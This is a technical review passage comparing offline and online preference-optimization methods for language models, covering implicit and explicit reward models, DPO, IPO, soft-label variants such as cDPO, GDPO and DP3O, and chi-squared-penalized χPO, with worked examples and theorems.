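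Tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave less extreme results. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, explicit reward models tended to be more accurate than implicit ones on the ordinary test set and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better. Implicit rewards therefore seem to generalize worse than explicit ones to new wording, but not to new subjects.

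This suggests how labels from a learned reward model could help without adding information. On-policy samples often express familiar ideas in new words, and the explicit model can label them sensibly when the policy's own implicit reward would not. Training on those labels would teach the policy something the original comparisons implied but direct training missed. However, Razin and colleagues measured how accurately reward models rank responses, so we can't infer from their results how much of the gap between trained policies this effect explains.

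### Whether judging requires writing

Razin and colleagues reject the generation-verification gap as an explanation for the difference in accuracy, because an implicit reward measures probability relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers one time in a billion. If another policy makes every correct answer about 2.7 times as likely and leaves the others almost unchanged, its implicit reward at $\beta=1$ is about 1 point higher for correct answers. That policy ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but it still almost never produces a correct answer.

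They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. On new networks, implicit reward models based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but the implicit models generated no valid routes.

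This conflicts with the claim by Swamy and colleagues that explicit models rank held-out comparisons better because policies are harder to learn. Here writing was much harder than judging, yet the implicit models judged as well as the explicit ones. The task may have suited the implicit models, though, because much of the judging consists of checking whether each step follows an existing connection, which fits a reward that adds up token by token. A summary is harder to judge one word at a time.

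The theoretical disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two groups define a generator differently. Razin and colleagues require it to produce correct answers reasonably often, while Swamy and colleagues mean the policy that is optimal for a given reward and penalty. The policy in the one-in-a-billion example meets the second definition for a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others. It rarely succeeds because the reward is small relative to the penalty, but its token probabilities must still reflect which beginnings can lead to a correct answer. Razin and colleagues' theorem therefore proves that a policy that rarely produces correct answers can have an accurate implicit reward, but not that such a reward can be learned from as few comparisons as an explicit one.

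It also does not refute the proposal that reinforcement learning on a simple reward narrows the search for a policy. Both effects could contribute to the online advantage, and the results on two-word summaries give some reason to think that wording is not the whole explanation. In Razin and colleagues' simplified theory, implicit rewards fail on unseen words even when a response is one word long, so labels from an explicit model should still have helped, but the online round gained about 1 point at most. However, the two-word summaries may have reused so many familiar words that this weakness rarely mattered.

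## The case for training on preference probabilities instead of hard labels

An explicit reward model also estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to the other, which is information that a hard label lacks. Part of the online advantage might come from these estimates, and an offline learner could use them without generating any responses. Zhang and colleagues built their offline method, DP3O, on this idea.

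### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by $\Delta$, so that people prefer the first with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. A label that records one person's choice is a single draw from that probability, and Fisher information measures how much such a draw reveals about $\Delta$. The log-likelihood has slope $1-p$ in $\Delta$ if the first response wins and $-p$ if it loses. The information is the average squared slope:

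$$I(\Delta)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The last column below gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate $\Delta$ with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward difference | Preference for the better response | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

Labels on a one-sided pair give little information about the difference $\Delta$ because the worse response rarely wins. At $\Delta = 4$, it wins about once in 56 comparisons. Among 100 labels it might win once or three times, and those counts imply differences of about 4.6 and 3.5. The same labels estimate $p$ quite well, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the optimal policy depends on $\Delta$ because it multiplies the reference policy's odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$.

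An exact soft label $p$ would give $\Delta$ directly, as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but an estimated one has the same weakness as the hard labels. An error of one percentage point in the estimate of $p$ changes the implied difference by about 0.04 for an evenly matched pair and by about 0.57 for a pair whose true difference is 4.

A hard label can also record the majority's choice, or the response with the higher score, instead of one person's judgement. Enough individual judgements average out to the right probability, but majority labels don't, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label every time.

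### Why the reward range enters exponentially

When the difference $\Delta$ is large, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-\Delta}$. Guarantees that fitting the labels well yields accurate rewards therefore tend to contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, such as $e^{4\beta R}$ in the batch-size condition of Kim and colleagues.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) seeks to remove this dependence in online RLHF with fresh labels. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model, bounded rewards and the usual KL penalty. Choosing which responses to compare could reduce the number of labels needed. In the table above, measuring a reward difference of 10 directly takes about 88,000 labels. Using four intermediate responses to split it into five steps of 2 takes about 950 labels in total for the same precision. An offline learner can do this only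 if the dataset happens to contain the intermediate responses.

The exponential factor can also make an error in the reward difference look more harmful than it is in practice, because a policy can avoid a bad response without an exact estimate of how bad it is. With two responses, an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, mistaking a reward difference of 10 for one of 8 raises the worse response's probability only from 0.005% to 0.03%.

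### Reward differences that grow without limit

A more immediate danger is that DPO can overfit pairs whose labels all name the same winner, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so if every label agrees, the best fit is an infinite $m$, and the policy never gives the loser. The KL penalty can't prevent this, whatever the value of $\beta$.

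Such unanimity is common in small samples. When the true preference is 80%, three independent judges all choose the better response 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the labels are always unanimous, so only what the network learns from similar comparisons can limit the difference.

They trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO value preferences. Their general objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x))\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

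where $\mu$ is the policy that supplies the competing responses and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.33% is then worth as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, and certainty has infinite value. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, so no preference is worth more than 1.

The finite target follows from this choice. Let $h=m/\beta$, the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser since the reference policy. IPO's squared-error loss treats each pair in both orders. With the winner first the error is $(h-1/\beta)^2$, and with the loser first it is $h^2$. Their sum is smallest halfway between, at $h=1/(2\beta)$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, the conflicting targets average to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. For two responses that the reference policy gives equally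 often and $\beta=0.1$, the fitted policies have these odds:

| Share of labels for A | Odds of A under DPO | Odds of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 80% | about a million to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 to 1 |

IPO keeps differences from growing without limit, but it doesn't recover the strength of a preference from a single label, so a close contest and an obvious one start with the same target. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) describe an odd consequence in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If the data ranks C above B and B above A, IPO puts C two target distances above A. Adding a comparison that C wins against A reduces the gap to 1.33 target distances, although the new label should make the ranking more certain.

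Runaway differences also can't fully explain the online advantage, because Tang and colleagues used IPO for both their offline and online runs, and the online runs still did better.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable because its reward model fits the labels imperfectly. An explicit reward model would also need infinite score differences to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but developers regularise it, which keeps the scores moderate. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

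### What the winner loses

An infinite difference between winner and loser doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes likely. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every loser zero probability and every winner some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset. In this setting, $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

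They show how this can happen with a policy that draws each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary has four words, all equally likely at first, and the preference data ranks "very nice view" above "very dull view". DPO raises the score of "nice" and lowers that of "dull" by the same amount. When each score has changed by 5, the probability of "very nice view" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.004%, and that of "nice nice nice" has risen to 96%.

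A soft label would eventually stop these scores from moving, but it might do so too late. With a soft label of 80% and $\beta=1$, each score moves by only 0.69, and the winner's probability rises to 2.2%. With $\beta=0.1$, each score moves by 6.9, and the repeated word gets more than 99% of the probability. The policy then predicts the preference between the two original phrases exactly but almost never writes either of them.

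### Weighting pairs by confidence

The most direct remedy is to replace the recorded 1 with a probability, $\hat p$. Developers can estimate it by asking several people, or from the scores of an AI judge. The conservative variant of DPO, cDPO, uses the loss

$$-\hat p\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The gradient of the soft-label loss pushes up the winner's probability in proportion to $\hat p-\sigma(m)$, the soft label minus the policy's implied preference. The push stops when the two are equal and reverses if the policy is more confident than the label.

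Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, object that matching the label isn't the same as generating good text. Their alternative, GDPO, multiplies the implicit difference by $2\hat p-1$ before it enters the usual DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

At the start of training, when $m=0$, GDPO and cDPO have gradients of equal size. For a label of 55%, both gradients are a tenth as large as ordinary DPO's. By the time $m$ reaches 0.2, cDPO has matched the label and its gradient is zero, while GDPO's is almost as large as it was at the start. If the label is exactly 50%, GDPO's gradient is always zero, but cDPO removes any difference between the two implicit rewards. Furuta and colleagues consider that correction unnecessary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, equally preferred responses have equal rewards,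 so the correction makes the reward estimate more accurate.

To illustrate their objection, they trained reward functions on 500,000 examples involving 100 possible actions. Most of the data was concentrated around two actions, one of which had a low reward. The cDPO policy reproduced the preferences accurately but most often chose the low-reward action that was common in the data, whereas the DPO and GDPO policies put more probability on high-reward actions.

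This experiment is better evidence about the objective than about soft labels. Each policy was the data distribution multiplied by $\exp(r)$, which is the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ for the fitted reward. If cDPO's reward was accurate, its policy correctly favored a common but mediocre action under that KL penalty. DPO's rewards were apparently too large, which has much the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. Its hard labels probably marked the more likely winner, since 500,000 random draws from the preference probabilities should have led DPO and cDPO to nearly the same reward.

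GDPO also did better than hard-label DPO and cDPO in language-model experiments where Google's PaLM 2 supplied the soft labels. The improvement was largest when most labels showed only moderate confidence. Soft labels record the judge's confidence in its choice, which hard labels omit. An offline learner restricted to the original comparisons has no judge to supply these probabilities and must estimate them from the hard labels.

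### Copying reward differences

Fisch and colleagues do this by fitting an explicit reward model to the offline dataset and then training the policy to copy its differences on the same pairs. With $r$ for the explicit reward and $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit one, the distillation loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is reward distillation applied to offline pairs; Kim and colleagues analyse it on-policy. A reward model with finite scores gives the policy a finite target for every pair, and developers can compute all the scores before policy training begins.

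They prove that minimising this loss with the true reward yields the policy that maximises $J$, provided the pairs cover every possible response. The pairs need no labels, so a developer could add as many as the reward model can score. But no feasible dataset covers every response, and a fitted reward model may be wrong.

Their second proposal uses pessimism to deal with the wrong reward model. It maximises the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference policy across several plausible reward models. In practice, training fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best and adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This KL term reverses the usual order of the policies, so it averages over the reference policy's responses and can be estimated without sampling from the current policy. In the three-response example from the coverage argument,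 lowering both covered responses' implicit rewards by 0.1 leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises this penalty by 0.1. An offline method can therefore discourage the policy from shifting probability to unseen responses.

They tested these methods on Reddit summaries. So that the true preferences would be known, they first trained a reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it. They then selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons, depending on the set. In the full data, the longer summary won 61% of the comparisons with a clear difference in length. All the methods that copied an explicit reward outperformed DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time. The best method in that range used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different preference for length.

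That success depended on knowing which bias to look for. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where nobody had introduced a bias, the method with a single reward model won 48.2% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. The ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Copying an explicit reward seems to help mainly when the preference data is misleading in a way the developer can anticipate.

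### How DP3O mixes the two kinds of label

DP3O, short for Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization, copies probabilities instead of reward differences. It first fits an explicit preference model, called the teacher, to the offline dataset. Let $\hat p^+$ be the teacher's probability for the recorded winner. The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p^+\big)\log\sigma(m)+(1-\alpha)(1-\hat p^+)\log\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

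Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha=0$ gives cDPO with a different soft label for each pair. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a teacher that assigns the recorded winner a probability of 70%, the target is 76%. If the teacher assigns it only 30%, the target is 44%, and training moves the policy slightly against the recorded label.

Mixing in the hard labels can partly correct the teacher's errors. If the labels are random draws from the true probability $p^*$, the average target is $\alpha p^*+(1-\alpha)\hat p$. A larger $\alpha$ gives the teacher's errors less weight but restores more of the randomness in the labels.

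Matching probabilities may also suit the available information better than matching rewards. Suppose the teacher's reward difference is 4 and the policy's is 6. The squared distillation loss is 4, the same as for differences of 0 and 2. In DP3O at $\alpha=0$, the excess loss is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, so DP3O puts little weight on large differences, which the labels measured poorly.

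### Whether the teacher is easier to fit

Zhang and colleagues support the first step with a theorem about preference models in general. Take a finite class $\mathcal F$ of preference models that contains the true one, and fit a member $\hat p$ to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\hat p,p^*)\big]\le\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n},\qquad D_H^2(a,b)=(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2+(\sqrt{1-a}-\sqrt{1-b})^2.$$

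The expectation is over new pairs from the same source as the data. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ is zero when two probabilities are equal and about 0.005 when they are 80% and 74%. With a million candidate models, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.003.

The same theorem applies to explicit and implicit models, so any difference between them must come from the sizes of their classes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the layer that turns hidden representations into a reward has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that turns them into token scores has about 103 million.

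In one test, researchers randomised the winner of every training pair in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model for three passes from the same checkpoint. The explicit model's training loss stayed near the level of random guessing. The DPO model's training loss fell almost to zero, which means it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose.

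One label per pair leads to runaway reward differences when the model memorises the labels, so the test supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' suggestion that explicit reward models avoid this by underfitting. The test is weaker evidence about the size of the classes, because the explicit model has the same large network beneath its small final layer and could perhaps memorise the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and it requires the class to contain the true preferences. A smaller class is less likely to contain them, and Shi and colleagues showed that RLHF can do worse than DPO when its reward class is too restricted.

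### Less random labels, but a possible bias

The first theoretical argument for distillation is that soft labels reduce the variance of the loss. Suppose the true preference for A is 80% and the policy predicts 70%. A hard label for A gives a loss of $-\ln0.7=0.36$, and one for B gives $-\ln0.3=1.20$. A correct soft label always gives the weighted average, 0.53, so the expected loss stays the same but no longer varies with which label was sampled.

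Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, the loss with true probabilities varies no more from dataset to dataset than the loss with hard labels. The loss varies partly because datasets contain different pairs and partly because the same pair can receive different labels. Using true probabilities removes the variance due to labels. The published proof covers only $\alpha=0$, but the same argument works for a mixture of true probabilities and hard labels, where the variance due to labels is multiplied by $\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0.5$, three quarters of it disappears.

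A real teacher's probabilities are estimates, so replacing the labels introduces bias. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected cross-entropy between the true preferences and those the policy implies, and $\hat R(\pi)$ its DP3O loss on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' bound is

$$R(\pi)\le\hat R(\pi)+O\left(\sqrt{\hat V\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}\right)+O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat p-p^*\|_2\big).$$

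Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\hat V$ is the variance of the loss across the dataset. The last term accounts for the teacher's error. It is zero for DPO, where $\alpha=1$, so DP3O improves the bound only if its reduction in variance more than offsets this term.

Together, the two theorems show that the benefit of distillation depends on the sizes of the teacher and policy classes. The first implies that a well-specified teacher's error is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal P|/n}$, where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate teachers. The variance term that DP3O reduces is of order $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$. Both shrink at the same rate as the dataset grows, so distillation doesn't learn faster in the long run. It can improve the constant if the class of teachers is sufficiently smaller than the class of policies, a claim that the random-label test supports only indirectly.

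The bound's assumptions also exclude some practical difficulties. The proof assumes that the policy's implied probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, which rules out the runaway differences that make hard labels dangerous. It also treats the teacher as fixed, although the teacher learned from the same labels. A teacher that had memorised those labels would return probabilities close to 0 or 1, making distillation nearly the same as DPO.

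### How much of the gap DP3O closes

Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data, with 4,700 training prompts. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the true preferences and also evaluated the results. The policies and the teacher started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint. The runs below had no flipped labels. The average win rate combines comparisons with the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses, and the reward gain is relative to the starting model.

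| Method | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred responses | Average win rate | Reward gain | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 71.18% | 38.16% | 54.67% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Reward distillation | 79.51% | 49.66% | 64.59% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

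In the table, DP3O closes about half of the gap with iterative DPO in average win rate and about a third of the gap in reward, which falls short of the comparable performance they claim. It closes the most against the starting model's responses, at 71%, compared with 40% against the dataset's preferred responses. The saving in training time, about 42%, is clearer. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so DP3O's lead over reward distillation in particular could be partly luck.

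The poor result for cDPO is weak evidence against constant soft labels. cDPO gave every recorded winner a probability of 70%, chosen to match the rate of minority labels under the true preferences. But the recorded labels already included those minority judgements. For a true preference of 80%, the average target becomes $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$, so cDPO counted the same disagreement twice and learned preferences that were too weak.

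Other results support the value of an informative teacher. Every tested value of $\alpha$ below 1 did better than DPO, and an explicit teacher worked better than an implicit one. In another test, a language model acting as judge defined the true preferences, so the teacher's Bradley-Terry form no longer matched them. The explicit teacher picked the right winner 82.4% of the time, and its policy beat the starting model 77.1% of the time. A separate language model prompted to judge was right only 52.2% of the time, yet the policy trained on its probabilities still beat the starting model 70.4% of the time. These policies used no recorded labels, so a high win rate over the starting model doesn't require a teacher that usually picks the right winner.

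The gains were modest on larger models. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with DPO to 17.6% with DP3O for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. Reward distillation reached 16.6% for Mistral-7B and 17.3% for Llama-3-8B. The two DPO figures came from another group's paper, so differences in training could explain some of the improvement. DPO and DP3O had the same scores on MT-Bench.

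Iterative DPO trains on hard labels, because the policy learns only which of its responses the preference model ranked best and worst. When Zhang and colleagues used soft labels from the same preference model instead, the average win rate rose from 72.69% to 74.25%. Soft labels may therefore also help online training a little, but iterative DPO had most of its advantage over DPO without them.

### Why better predictions don't guarantee better responses

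The bound for DP3O applies to a policy's predictions on pairs like those in the offline dataset, while $J$ depends on the responses that the policy generates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower loss raises the expected reward. Song and colleagues connect the two, but only under a coverage condition. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues derive a guarantee on DP3O's generated responses, so the argument that follows is an inference from combining their theorems.

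The first step is to turn accurate probabilities into accurate reward differences. If the true and implicit differences both lie between $-B$ and $B$, the error in the reward difference is at most $1/\sigma'(B)$ times the error in probability, where $\sigma'(B)$ is the slope of the logistic function at $B$. For example, if the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences is 0.001, the root-mean-square error in the reward differences is at most about 0.2 when $B=2$ and about 1.3 when $B=4$. Soft targets help because a policy that fits them keeps its implicit differences finite, while with hard labels $B$ may have no limit.

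Soft labels don't help with the second step, from the offline pairs to the policy's own responses. DP3O's loss depends on the same implicit reward differences as DPO's, so by Song and colleagues' argument it also requires global coverage. In their three-response example, even with unlimited data and an exact teacher, DP3O can't distinguish the optimal policy from one that almost always outputs the unseen $y_3$.

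The bound measures the teacher's error on offline pairs, where it may be small, but the error could be much larger on the responses the policy comes to favour. More passes over the same pairs wouldn't reveal this, and raising $\alpha$ only shifts weight back to the hard labels on those pairs.

Standard RLHF can have a better guarantee even with the same fitted reward model, because Song and colleagues' theorem for it requires only local coverage. The RLHF policy is optimal for an explicit, bounded reward over all responses, including those outside the dataset. DP3O uses its teacher only on pairs that already have labels, so the teacher's predictions for other responses can affect the policy only through how the policy generalises from those pairs.

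## The case that better offline objectives can narrow the gap

Some failures of offline training may come from how existing methods use their data, in which case a better objective could avoid them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examines *overoptimisation*, in which a policy keeps improving on the fitted reward while its true quality falls. No offline method can prevent this if the dataset holds too little information, but the paper argues that the dataset often holds enough and that DPO fails to use it effectively.

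### Covering one policy instead of all of them

DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, which depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. *Single-policy coverage* concerns only the policy that the learner is trying to match, called the comparator. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average probability ratio on the policy's own responses:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

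Suppose a policy always gives the same response to a prompt. If the reference policy gives that response half the time, $C^\pi$ is 2, and if it gives it one time in 200, $C^\pi$ is 200. A method with a single-policy guarantee does nearly as well as any comparator policy with a small $C^\pi$, even if the data covers other policies poorly.

The usual way to get such a guarantee is pessimism. Suppose the data shows that response A is between 0.4 and 0.6 better than the reference policy's average. Response B appears in only a few comparisons, so its advantage could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.6, with a best estimate of 0.7. A learner that compares the best estimates chooses B, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the ranges and chooses A. The pessimistic learner may miss a better response, but it won't do much worse than A.

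In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that when the reward is linear in known features, the policy that maximises the reward that best fits the preference data can fail, while a pessimistic version comes close to the best possible rate under a coverage assumption. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved that their algorithm can compete with any target policy that the offline data covers.

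Neither method is easy to apply to language models. Huang and colleagues point out that the first relies on linear policies, and that the second has to find the best policy against the least favourable reward function that fits the data. They look for a penalty that has the same effect and is easy to compute.

### Why chi-squared is stricter than KL

Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which is the single-policy coverage in another form:

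$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while this average uses the ratio itself. The difference is visible in a policy that gives one response 10% of the time and splits the other 90% among the rest in the same proportions as the reference policy.

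| Reference probability of the response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 5,000 |

As the response becomes 10,000 times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence rises less than eightfold, while the chi-squared divergence rises about 12,000-fold. The weakness in Song and colleagues' local coverage is that the KL divergence changes so little as the response becomes rarer.

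The chi-squared divergence also matches the harm that reward errors can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences on pairs from the reference policy, and let $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If one response in the pair comes from $\pi$ instead, the average size of the error $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

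The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the last step holds because averaging $w^2$ over the reference policy's responses is the same as averaging $w$ over those of $\pi$.

Now suppose the learner maximises the fitted reward minus $\beta C^\pi$. The fitted reward can overrate its policy by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, but the penalty grows faster than that, so the overrating minus the penalty never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, without the KL penalty that $J$ includes. For any comparator $\pi^*$ among the learner's candidates,

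$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The first term is the most by which the fitted reward can underrate the comparator. The second is the penalty on the comparator, and the third is the remaining overoptimisation. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}})$ balances the last two for a total of $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, which doesn't depend on the coverage of any other policy. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $C^{\pi^*}=4$, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The same argument fails with a KL penalty because the KL divergence can stay small while $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ becomes very large.

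### A one-line change to DPO

This argument uses an explicit reward model. Huang and colleagues also derive a direct method, χPO, by repeating DPO's derivation with a different penalty.

Write $z$ for a response's probability ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and let the penalty be $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$ for some convex function $f$. If the best policy gives every response some probability, it satisfies

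$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(z)+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

For KL, $f(z)=z\ln z$, so $f'(z)$ is $\ln z$ plus a constant, which leads to DPO. For chi-squared alone, $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2$, but the best policy may then give poor responses no probability at all, and the formula breaks down. Adding the two penalties prevents this, because the KL part keeps every probability above zero. The derivative of the sum is

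$$f'(z)=z+\ln z.$$

χPO replaces DPO's implicit reward $\beta\ln z$ with $\beta(z+\ln z)$ and clips each implicit reward difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where true rewards range from 0 to $R$. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

The extra $z$ penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 8.8 times. This limit also applies to good responses, so one with a reference probability of 0.1% can't rise above 0.9%, even with the maximum reward.

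Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\lesssim B\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $B$ the largest implicit reward difference that any of them can have. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy class must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty.

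The right $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which the developer may not know. Choosing $\beta$ from the other quantities alone gives a bound that holds for every comparator at once, but it grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when $R=1$ and about 3,000 when $R=4$. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence on $R$ intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, though *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* proposes a way to remove it for online learners.

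### An example where the KL penalty fails

In one example, a prompt has four possible responses. The reference policy gives $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is again the number of comparisons, and $a_3$ the rest of the time. The learner knows that $a_0$ has a reward of 0.5, that $a_3$ has a reward of 0, and that one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a reward of 1 and the other 0. It doesn't know that $a_1$ is the one with a reward of 1.

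About 13% of datasets contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. The two candidate reward functions fit these datasets equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies for $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | Probability of $a_0$ | Probability of $a_2$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

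DPO ends up worse than the reference policy because it moves most of the probability to a worthless response that nobody has judged. Every response in the data becomes less likely, which is one possible cause of the falling probabilities researchers have observed with DPO. χPO starts from the same mistaken reward but mostly gives $a_0$, the best response the data covers.

A larger $\beta$ would help DPO, whose average reward is about 0.42 at $\beta=0.2$, but the stronger penalty also keeps it from moving fully to $a_0$. Huang and colleagues extend the example to two prompts and prove that no choice of $\beta$ solves the problem. With a constant probability, DPO falls short of a well-covered policy by at least $1/16$ when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\ln n)$, and by at least order $1/\ln n$ when $\beta$ is above it. For χPO the shortfall is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

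A simpler form of pessimism also fails on this example. It adds a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep the reference policy's responses likely, which is equivalent to the $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ penalty of Fisch and colleagues. The reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally often, so the penalty is the same whichever of them the learner favours. Earlier guarantees for this approach assumed that the class of reward functions is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), an assumption that does not hold for neural networks in general.

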